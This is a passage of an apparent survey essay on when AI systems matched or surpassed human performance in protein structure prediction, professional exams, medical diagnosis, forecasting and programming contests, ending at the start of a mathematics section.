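The advance began with evolutionary data. Many species carry versions of the same protein. When two amino acids touch in the folded chain, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes to fit, so positions that change together across many related sequences are probably close together in the fold. Researchers had this idea by the time of the first contests, but they compared positions two at a time, which could mistake indirect links for contacts. If position A touches B and B touches C, A and C also tend to change together, even if they don't touch. From about 2010, new statistical methods fitted all the pairs at once and could separate direct links from indirect ones.

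Researchers then trained neural networks on these patterns. The first networks predicted which pairs of amino acids were in contact, meaning within 8 ångströms of each other. By 2018 both Jinbo Xu's group and DeepMind were predicting distances, which constrain a protein's shape far more than contacts do.

Xu's program kept only the most likely distance for each pair of amino acids, while AlphaFold kept the whole range of possibilities and turned it into a penalty. In simplified form, a distance to which the network gives probability p has a penalty of −ln p. If the network gives a 60% chance that two amino acids are 6 to 7 ångströms apart and a 2% chance that they are 12 to 13 apart, the penalty for that pair is 0.5 in a shape with the first distance and 3.9 in a shape with the second. AlphaFold corrected these penalties for distances that are common anyway, added some ordinary physics, and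 adjusted the chain step by step until the total penalty stopped falling. Most groups had assumed that this last stage needed an elaborate folding program, as had DeepMind's team until halfway through the contest.

AlQuraishi credited about half of AlphaFold's gain to such ideas and half to the engineering of its network, which benefited from enough staff and computing power to test many designs quickly.

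For the 2020 contest DeepMind built a new system, AlphaFold 2. Lupas and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The program searches databases for related sequences and lines them up.
2. An attention network, a design that came from language processing, chooses which of these sequences to concentrate on and drafts a map of distances.
3. It uses the draft to choose again, and repeats this many times, in some cases over a hundred.
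4. Another part of the network turns the result into positions for the atoms.

DeepMind trained all these parts together (end to end) on laboratory-determined structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. In the first AlphaFold, training improved the distance predictions, and a separate procedure then built the shape. In AlphaFold 2, errors in the finished shape led to corrections in every part of the network, including the part that reads the related sequences.

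End-to-end training was not enough by itself. AlQuraishi entered an end-to-end model in 2018, and it did badly, partly because of technical problems with the submission and partly because it used much less evolutionary information. Zhou, Litfin and Zhan (2023), in *3 = 1 + 2*, argue that earlier work on predicting distances and chain angles had foreshadowed the leap. That is fair as a history of the ideas, but hardly anyone expected the leap to be so large.

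AlphaFold 2's median GDT over all the proteins in the 2020 contest was 92.4. It scored above 90 on about two thirds of the 96 units assessed (whole proteins or separate parts of them), and other groups had a better model for only four. On the hardest units, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, while the next best model scored below 60.

One assessor, Nick Grishin, said that the unidentified group was either close to solving the problem or cheating. Lupas's laboratory had X-ray data on a protein that it had failed to interpret for almost a decade, so nobody could have looked up the answer. The laboratory solved the structure easily with AlphaFold 2's models.

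### A task without a human scale

Protein structure prediction has no range of unaided human skill from beginner to champion, as chess does, because nobody can read a sequence of 300 amino acids and write down where each one sits in space. Any program that did slightly better than chance in the 1990s was therefore already ahead of all unaided people.

Specialists who predict structures use software, and CASP has long ranked their teams alongside fully automatic servers. Human judgement used to help, for example in choosing templates, but its contribution shrank, so beating the expert teams has come to mean beating other programs. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, already reported that servers were catching up with the expert teams. For the protein that Lupas's laboratory had struggled with, 12 of the 20 highest-ranked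 groups submitted one public server's answer, some with small changes. In 2024 the best single entrant for individual proteins was a server.

The results of Foldit, an online game in which people fold proteins for points, are a closer measure of human skill. Susume (2018) recalls in a post on the game's forum, *Google-owned AI DeepMind wins CASP 13 protein folding competition*, that Foldit players entered the 2012 and 2014 contests. On one protein listed by the fan-written Foldit Wiki, the best server scored 66.2, the best expert team 66.0 and the fifth-ranked Foldit entry 42.0. One protein is weak evidence, and the players also relied on a computer to score each shape they tried.

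A December 2026 test gives a better idea of what general knowledge can do without a specialised network, though it tested machines rather than people. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) had 12 general-purpose coding agents predict the structures of proteins from the 2024 contest. The agents could write programs but could not use other neural networks. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, had a mean GDT of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. From the sequence alone, even a system with very wide knowledge did little better than chance.

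Laboratory measurement is the most informative comparison, but it is also the standard against which predictions are scored. A GDT score can therefore show that a program has matched the laboratory, but not that it has surpassed it. The retinopathy test had the same limit.

Some cases suggest that models are occasionally more accurate than measured structures. Daniel Rigden, an assessor in 2020, studied 105 amino acids where good models disagreed with the measured structure. He found that 64 were near points where neighbouring molecules in the crystal press on the protein, so the models may have been closer to its natural shape. For one protein measured by magnetic resonance, the best models fitted the raw data better than the laboratory's structure did.

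Protein structure is therefore a poor fit for the list of crossings. In the contests, predictions for the hardest proteins took 26 years, from 1994 to 2020, to go from chance to laboratory accuracy. Scores rose by roughly 65 points, and about two thirds of the rise came in the last four years. The 26 years look similar to the 30 that Go programs needed to get from a beginner's level to a champion's, but neither endpoint for proteins is a human skill level.

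Lupas and colleagues fear that predicting protein structure was too hard for the human mind. That is plausible for the mapping from sequence to structure, which depends on weak patterns spread over many sequences. But people collected the structures, found the evolutionary signal and designed the networks.

### What stayed hard

No group stood out in the 2022 contest, and most of the best ones used AlphaFold 2 in some way, according to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023). In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) found almost no gain on single proteins between 2022 and 2024, because most models already agreed with experiment as closely as the measurements allow. Most of the remaining trouble was with large proteins. Of the 21 units on which even the best model scored below 90, 18 came from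 proteins with at least 500 amino acids.

Most proteins work in groups. Predictions of how they fit together improved greatly in 2022, two years after predictions of single proteins did. Predictions for groups improved less in 2024, when the average score for the contacts between proteins was about 0.8 out of 1.

Antibodies attached to their targets are the hardest complexes to predict, because the two partners did not evolve together and their sequences contain no record of which amino acids touch. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, released during the 2024 contest, relies less on such records and also handles RNA, DNA and small molecules, but it was only modestly better than AlphaFold 2 overall. The best group on antibody complexes combined several versions of AlphaFold with an older physics-based method and still did poorly on three of eight.

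AlphaFold 3 beat every entrant at placing drug-like molecules on proteins. Its median error was just over 1 ångström, roughly the accuracy a chemist needs to choose the next compound to make, so about half its answers were good enough. But these proteins were well studied, and such methods do much worse on new ones. Entrants did poorly at predicting how tightly the molecules bind, even when they were given the measured structures.

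For RNA, neural networks did no better than traditional methods in 2024, and both failed on almost every molecule without a known relative. The probable cause is a shortage of examples. The Protein Data Bank added only 116 RNA-only structures that year.

Proteins that switch between shapes were also difficult. Of ten molecules and complexes with several distinct shapes, the assessors counted five as partial successes, and a group accurately predicted a previously unknown shape in only one case.

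*Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) notes that the effects of mutations are another weak point. The networks learn mainly from a family of related sequences, which one changed amino acid barely alters. The failure would also hardly change the GDT, because putting one amino acid in entirely the wrong place in a protein of 300 lowers the score by a third of a point.

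CASP (2026) described the 2024 results as a sign of a "performance plateau" and built its 2026 contest around these weak areas. The results came out at the end of November. 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin won several first places, including those for single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's program runs several prediction systems side by side and selects among their answers. The rankings only compare the entrants with one another, so they don't show whether the best models of antibody complexes match experiment more closely than they did in 2024.

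## Academic exams, expert questions and forecasting tournaments

AlphaFold only predicts structures, but a language model can attempt any test that can be put into words. Testers give it the questions as text, grade its answers with the key used for people, and find where its score would rank among human candidates. A single training run can therefore move a model through part of the human range on dozens of tests.

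The best-known case is from March 2023, when OpenAI published results for GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 on more than 30 exams. It had not trained either model for any particular exam. The table gives some of the percentiles OpenAI reported. A percentile is the share of human candidates the model outscored.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| US bar exam (licence to practise law) | 10th | 90th |
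| LSAT (law school admission) | 40th | 88th |
| GRE quantitative (graduate admission) | 25th | 80th |
| GRE verbal | 63rd | 99th |
| SAT mathematics (college admission) | 70th | 89th |
| GRE writing | 54th | 54th |

The same model produced every score in the last column, so the five large gains are closer to one piece of evidence about how fast AI has improved than to five.

### The bar exam and medical licensing

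The most quoted of these results, GPT-4's 90th percentile on the bar exam, was probably much too high. Eric Martínez's *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024) found that the figure matched a comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed the previous July and score well below the usual average. Compared with a July group, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile. Martínez put it at about the 62nd among first-time candidates and the 48th among those who passed.

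GPT-4 was weakest on the essays. Its written work was only at about the 15th percentile among people who passed, and that may be too high, because the graders had not followed the official scoring guidelines. Martínez did reproduce the multiple-choice score. GPT-4 had therefore reached the level of a typical new lawyer on the exam as a whole, but not the top tenth.

Progress on medical questions was similarly quick, with models going from failing to far above the pass mark in about a year. MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, on which a pass is roughly 60%. Google's Med-PaLM, a language model adapted to medicine, scored 67.6% in December 2022, about 17 points above the previous best. Its successor reached 86.5% in May 2023. That November, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft scored 90.2% with GPT-4 by improving the prompts, with no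 extra medical training.

### Harder questions: MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, covers 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. Crowd workers without special knowledge scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert level at about 90%, based on the top candidates in real exams. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Google's Gemini Ultra reached 90.0% in December 2023, so models took a little over three years to go from slightly above the crowd workers to the estimated expert level. Some MMLU questions are faulty, so there was then little room left to measure further gains.

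GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry from late 2023, was meant to be harder to answer by looking things up. People who held or were working towards doctorates wrote the questions. Experts in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognised. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour on each question. The best model at the time scored 39%.

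With four options, blind guessing earns 25%, which makes low scores look better than they are. If a candidate either knows the answer or guesses at random, a score of s means knowing a share of

(s − 0.25) / 0.75

of the answers. By this measure the experts knew 53%, the outsiders 12% and the 2023 model 19%. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in December 2024, which corresponds to 84%.

The experts' 65% is for the wider collection, while o3's 87.7% is for Diamond, a subset limited to questions on which experts had agreed, so the two scores are not quite comparable. The 2023 model scored about the same on Diamond as on the wider collection, judging by the one-year gain of 48.9 points that Margondai and colleagues cite. OpenAI recruited experts who scored about 70% on Diamond, and its o1 model scored 78% in September 2024. Against either human baseline, models went from well below experts to above them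 in about a year.

Humanity's Last Exam, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 2,500 questions from nearly a thousand contributors. It includes only questions that the leading models of the time had failed, so the first scores, all below 10%, were low partly by design. In November 2025 Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. The best models have probably passed that score in the year since.

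Even an up-to-date score could not show when AI passed through the human range on this exam, because nobody has published results for a group of people who took the whole exam, and no one person could be expected to do well in all of its subjects. Parts of the answer key are also unreliable. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it examined.

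### What an exam score leaves out

Practice questions for public exams are widely available online, so contamination is a persistent concern. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for passages that matched its exam questions, ran each exam again without the matching questions, and reported the lower of the two scores. This method finds copies but can miss a paraphrase or a discussion of the same problem.

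Exams also seldom penalise misplaced confidence. A candidate who is wrong but confident usually gets the same mark as one who is wrong but admits being unsure, though a patient or client would much prefer the second. When Humanity's Last Exam came out, the models' stated confidence differed from their actual success rate by more than 70 percentage points on average, according to Margondai and colleagues.

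Multiple-choice questions also leave out part of the real task. A medical exam question gives the symptoms, history and test results in one paragraph, followed by a short list of possible diagnoses, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that exam-style tests therefore overstate what models can do and hide model habits such as settling on a diagnosis too early or ordering tests indiscriminately.

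### Diagnosis by asking questions

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built a test that restores those decisions, using 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. It runs as follows:

1. The doctor or AI system gets two or three sentences about the patient, such as a man of 52 in Argentina with a fever and failing lungs.
2. It can ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis.
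3. A language model that holds the full case, called the gatekeeper, answers only what the player asked. If the published case does not include a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would reveal that the player was on the wrong track.
4. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. The system also adds up the cost of the tests and visits.

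Physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. The grading model's scores mostly matched those of physicians, and where they differed, the model's were usually too strict. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases while developing their system, partly because many had appeared after the models' training data ended.

The diagnostic system MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of three likely diseases, the second picks tests that would distinguish them, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency. One patient had repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve disease. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to an earlier stomach operation and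 a diet with almost no fruit, tested for vitamin C and found scurvy.

The physicians in the 2025 version could not use a search engine. Microsoft's newer study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, also tested physicians who could consult textbooks and online references. The results below come from 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the study's manuscript.

| Who diagnosed the 304 journal cases | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
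|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | about 22% | Not given |
| Physicians with references | about 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget limit | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Using references closed about a quarter of the physicians' gap with MAI-DxO. The panel of five roles made diagnosis cheaper but added only four points of accuracy to GPT-5, so most of MAI-DxO's advantage came from the underlying model. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, scored 49.3% on the same cases, more than the physicians later scored with references.

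Microsoft also tested MAI-DxO and physicians on 325 emergency department cases that were more typical. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of them correctly and physicians 47%, so its lead did not depend only on rare diseases.

These results do not show that MAI-DxO is superhuman at diagnosis, because the test did not include the best human diagnosticians. The physicians were generalists working alone. In practice, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), such difficult cases usually go to specialists or teams from several fields. They would surely do better than 36%, though nobody has measured by how much.

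No real patients took part either. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently. Google has already tested its system AMIE with patients at the same hospital. In a study published in October 2026, 98 patients described their symptoms to AMIE before a clinic visit, while a physician supervised every conversation live. It was a feasibility study, so it mainly shows that such consultations can be run.

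The gap between AI performance on exams and in practice is wider in jobs that take many steps. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

In 2026 the accounting software company Digits reported that AI had passed a human baseline on a routine accounting task. It compared its own product, general language models and a human baseline on the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses, and a panel of accountants judged the results. Five general models beat the human baseline, which none had done in the company's earlier tests. Digits' own product scored 97.8%, 17 points more than the best general model, which implies a score of about 81% for that model and less for the human baseline. A human score that low is surprising for bookkeeping,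 so the comparison depends heavily on who the people were and how much they knew about the businesses. Digits also had an interest in the outcome, since it sells the winning product.

### Forecasting: questions without an answer key

Forecasters answer questions about events that have not happened yet, so no answer can be in a model's training data. The forecasting website Metaculus has compared people and machines on such questions since 2024. Its human team is ten professionals chosen for their forecasting record. The machines are bots that typically search the news and then use one or more language models to estimate a probability.

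Between January and April 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that no bot could copy them. Metaculus then formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. Picking the ten best on the shared questions would have rewarded luck. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

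The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question it is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots give an event a 50% chance, the professionals give it 60%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.5/0.6), or about −18. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
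|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| May–August 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots would score −20 if they always gave the eventual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By the summer of 2026, the equivalent shortfall was about 0.25%. The bots did not improve steadily over the first four seasons, but nearly all of the gap disappeared between June 2025 and the start of 2026.

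In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026), writing for Metaculus, calls the summer result a win for the professionals "but without significance". The difference was too small, compared with the variation from question to question, to show which team was better. Metaculus had warned in the spring that a narrow result "should not be confused with a tie". The true gap that spring could plausibly have been anywhere from 4.9 points in the professionals' favour to 2.4 in the bots'. Both ends of that range are far from the 20-point gap of a year earlier.

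The near-tie applies to a team of the best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08, because the many weak ones lowered the median. Individually, four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring, though Wilson's comparison of individuals is noisier than the team comparison.

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026 two people finished ahead of the best bot, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August that summer, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, against 621 for the best person, and bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, a company that enters bots in the contest, had written a year earlier that language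 models could not compete with the best forecasters, but now thought they were close. When the season ended in September, AI systems took the first two places, and AFP reported that no AI had won the cup before. Because the cup has so few questions and so many entrants, luck plays a larger part in who wins it than in the team comparison.

A third test, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, compares models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with models answering newer questions.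 Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, but the objection is sound, and the adjustment gets less reliable as the human forecasts age. Metaculus avoids the problem because its professionals and bots forecast the same events in the same season.

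## Programming contests: from average competitor to first place

In a programming contest, people get a handful of new problems and write programs to solve them. A server checks each program in seconds by running it on hidden tests, which check that its answers are right and that it is fast enough. One problem of medium difficulty gives two strings of letters and asks whether someone typing the first could end up with the second by pressing backspace in place of some letters. For example, "ababa" can become "ba" this way, but not "bb". The strings can be 100,000 letters long, so trying every combination of backspaces would take far too long, and contestants have to find a faster method.

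### Four contests

The website Codeforces has run programming contests several times a week since 2010 and gives contestants Elo-style ratings based on who finishes ahead of whom. People compete from home without supervision. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), Codeforces has banned AI tools during contests since September 2024 but cannot check whether contestants comply. Recent human ratings may therefore partly reflect help from AI, though the ratings of contestants who rely on it without the underlying skill tend to fall.

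At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), secondary-school students work alone on three problems for five hours on each of two days. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, with partial credit for subtasks such as a version with smaller inputs. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best result on each subtask. About the top twelfth of contestants win gold medals.

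At the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), each university team of three shares one computer for five hours. A program earns credit only if it passes every test. Teams rank by problems solved and then by time, with 20 minutes added for each wrong submission on a problem they eventually solve. The top four teams win gold.

At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, twelve of the world's best programmers compete in each of two divisions. The algorithm division has a few very hard problems with exact solutions and ranks finalists by points, then by time. The heuristic division has a single open-ended problem, and the finalist with the best answer wins, even if that answer isn't perfect.

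### Sampling a million programs

DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first system to compete with people at this level. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe how they trained language models on public code and then on past contest problems. Any single program the models wrote was probably wrong, so AlphaCode relied on sampling, which means generating many different answers to the same problem:

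1. The models write up to a million programs for each problem, half in Python and half in C++.
2. AlphaCode runs each program on the example tests printed with the problem and discards those that fail, which is about 99% of them.
3. Another model invents more test inputs. AlphaCode runs the surviving programs on these and groups together the ones that give the same outputs.
4. It submits one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of ten. Wrong programs fail in many different ways, while correct ones agree, so a large group is more likely to be right.

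In simulations of ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, AlphaCode finished on average in the top 54.3% of entrants. Its estimated rating of 1238 was higher than those of 72% of people who had competed in the previous six months. AlphaCode ranks higher by the second measure, probably because strong contestants enter more often. Both measures compare it with people who choose to enter such contests, so the median competitor is well above a beginner's level. Earlier language models had solved only 1 to 5% of problems on comparable tests.

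Generating more programs brought AlphaCode diminishing returns. Its best version solved 21.0% of a set of unseen problems with 1,000 programs per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. A thousandfold increase in test-time compute added 13 percentage points.

A better model helped far more. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor to AlphaCode built on Gemini, with a second model that estimated how likely each program was to be correct. On 12 newer contests, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the problems, compared with 25% for AlphaCode, and did better than an estimated 85% of entrants. Like AlphaCode, it sampled up to a million programs per problem, but it needed only about 100 to match AlphaCode's results with a million.

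### Learning to reason and check

Reasoning models put more of the computation into each attempt. During training, the model writes out its reasoning and then a program, and a computer tests the program. Training then makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct programs more likely. OpenAI has not published its full recipe, but *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) details a version used at the chip company NVIDIA. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem and gets a reward of 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for any other. Training compares each attempt with the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the average is 0.25, so a success is 0.75 above it and a failure 0.25 below. If all 16 fail or all succeed, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the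 comparison, so it improves mainly on problems it solves only some of the time.

A small NVIDIA model improved mostly by imitating a stronger one. Training on reasoning written by the stronger model raised the small model's score on the 2025 IOI problems from 21.7% to 46.7% of the maximum, and trial-and-reward training then raised it to 48.5%.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how OpenAI's models did in simulations of Codeforces contests held between December 2023 and August 2024. All but the first model in the table are reasoning models, and o1-ioi is a version of o1 with extra training on programming.

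| System | Estimated rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, without selection among many programs | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, with selection | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem, as DeepMind had. Codeforces awards more points for faster solutions, which favors a model that can work on every problem at once. To reduce this advantage, OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. The best human competitors were still ahead of o3 and solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

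GPT-4o was rated more than 400 points below AlphaCode, a system over two years older. This is partly because AlphaCode specialised in contest problems and could try up to a million programs on each one, while GPT-4o was a general model that answered without reasoning at length. The ratings also come from different contests and comparison groups, so similar ratings can correspond to different percentiles. AlphaCode's 1238 put it ahead of 72% of people, while o1-preview's 1258 put it ahead of only 62%.

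The 2024 IOI allows a more informative comparison because two OpenAI systems attempted the same six problems. The first, o1-ioi, competed under contest conditions. It wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, and a selection procedure designed by people chose 50 to submit for each problem. Much like AlphaCode's, the procedure grouped programs by their outputs on invented inputs, and it also scored each group. The system scored 213 points out of 600, at the 49th percentile. Choosing 50 programs at random would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, o1-ioi would have scored 362, just over the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the procedure did not select all the ones it needed.

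OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems without the elaborate selection procedure, and o3 scored 395.64. For each problem, OpenAI chose 50 of 1,024 programs by taking those on which o3 had spent the most computation. In training, o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow but simple second program and compared the two programs' results on small inputs.

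Training o3 also took much more computing power than training o1, so this doesn't show that learned checking is better than hand-built selection. OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, although it searched the training data for the problems and found no sign of them.

Models still perform better with procedures built around them. In *Solvita* (2026), three models had estimated Codeforces ratings between 2700 and 2850 on their own, and above 3000 when they worked in a loop that refined their solutions. The contests used date from mid-2024, so any model trained much later could have seen the problems in training.

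### First place

At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system scored higher than all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). That put it at the 98th percentile, up from the 49th percentile that o1-ioi reached a year earlier.

The table compares AI systems with the best human entrants in four contests from 2025 and 2026. The AI systems competed outside the official rankings.

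| Contest | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | OpenAI: 1.65 trillion points | 1.81 trillion points |
| ICPC finals, 2025 | OpenAI: 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 problems |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | OpenAI: 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
| IOI, 2026 | NVIDIA: 535.4 points | 498.27 points |

At the ICPC finals in September 2025, GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and an experimental OpenAI model solved the last one on its ninth submission (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). Google's Gemini solved 10, which would have placed it second among the 139 university teams. No university team solved one of those 10, a problem about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming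 Contest World Finals*, note that the organisers confirmed Google's solutions but did not examine the system that produced them.

AI also improved rapidly in heuristic contests. In May 2025 an agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI finished 21st in an open AtCoder contest with over 1,000 human participants, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. That summer OpenAI's model led for most of the ten-hour AtCoder final, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it and won by about 9.5%. Sakana AI later won an open heuristic contest against 804 people, using $1,300 of computing.

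In 2026 an OpenAI system won both AtCoder finals, heuristic and algorithm. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour people, but Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). A year earlier OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter the algorithm division, but in 2026 the system solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the twelve finalists solved. The point values on AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) imply that the best human solved three.

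The system took hours to solve each of the two hardest problems. It solved one in about three hours and the other last. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the contest that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it to increase test-time compute. It had no internet access. Minaiev also said that OpenAI's systems could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. OpenAI sponsored the event, but AtCoder provided the problems and judging.

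NVIDIA ran its system on the IOI problems during the 2026 contest, before they became public, and kept to the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. The system worked in five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote 200 programs per problem, submitted ten different ones and used their scores to write the next batch. In the last round, it wrote 1,000. Ficek and colleagues call it the first AI system to outscore the top human on an IOI problem set.

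IOI officials did not supervise the run, which used up to 760 graphics processors, while each contestant had one computer. Five later runs without the special last round averaged 521.7, but the lowest scored 495.0, just below the best contestant. The IOI is also only for school students, so beating its winner does not show that a system is better than the best human programmer. The AtCoder algorithm final is stronger evidence of superhuman performance, because its finalists are among the best in the world at any age.

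In March 2026 another AI system came first in three consecutive live Codeforces rounds. AI had been in the middle of the Codeforces field in December 2021, so it took a little over four years to reach the top. At the IOI, AI went from the middle of the field to above the winner in two years.

### Did the 2025 benchmarks miss something?

On two benchmarks published in 2025, AI models were well behind the best human contestants. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng et al., 2025) tested models on problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI. With one attempt and no tools, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Olympiad medallists analysed the models' failures and concluded that models did well on problems that needed a lot of careful coding but struggled when the hard part was finding the right idea. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong et al., 2025) tested 34 models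 on 403 problems from 14 informatics olympiads, and GPT-5 reached about the 82nd percentile of contestants.

Both results are consistent with the medals AI systems won in the same year, because the two benchmarks measured how well models did with less help. The medal-winning systems made many attempts and could test their programs, which the models in *LiveCodeBench Pro* could not do.

Later results counter most of these findings. The 2026 AtCoder algorithm final tested the weakness the medallists had described, because its problems require much thought and relatively little code. The evidence from *LiveCodeBench Pro* itself is less direct. Ficek and colleagues found that GLM-5.2, one of their comparison models, solved 83.8% of the benchmark's problems in a single attempt, but that figure combines all difficulty levels, so it does not show how many hard problems the model solved.

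The evidence for the IOI is much clearer. In November 2026, Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had earned full marks on three years of contest problems. Both could write and run their own tests, but they received no scores while working and had to decide when a program was finished. The 2026 problems were released after the models were trained, and the best human earned 83% of the points on them. Each attempt cost about $5 to $6, so full marks no longer required hundreds of processors.

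A model's score still depends heavily on how people use it. Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, gave GPT-5.5 three IOI problems at a medium reasoning setting and took its first program for each, without giving it feedback. Averaged over 81 runs per problem, it scored above the average contestant on one problem, below the average contestant on the other two, and below the gold medallists' average on all three.

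## Competition mathematics: from school problems to a perfect olympiad score

School mathematics contests often require a numerical answer, which a computer can check against an answer key. Mathematical olympiads require a proof, and somebody has to check every step. By the end of 2024, language models had beaten the best recorded human score on a large set of problems with numerical answers. In July 2026, AI systems earned full marks for proofs at the leading olympiad, and four months later one of them helped to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1859.

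### The MATH problems

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presented 12,500 problems from American contests for secondary-school students. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the task is to find how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is 7, made up of one yellow pair and six pairs of different colours. A model gets credit only if its final answer matches the key.

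The language models of the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Six university students provided a human baseline by attempting 20 of the problems in an hour without a calculator. The table compares the students with the successive best models on the same scale.

| Score | Who or what |
|---|---|
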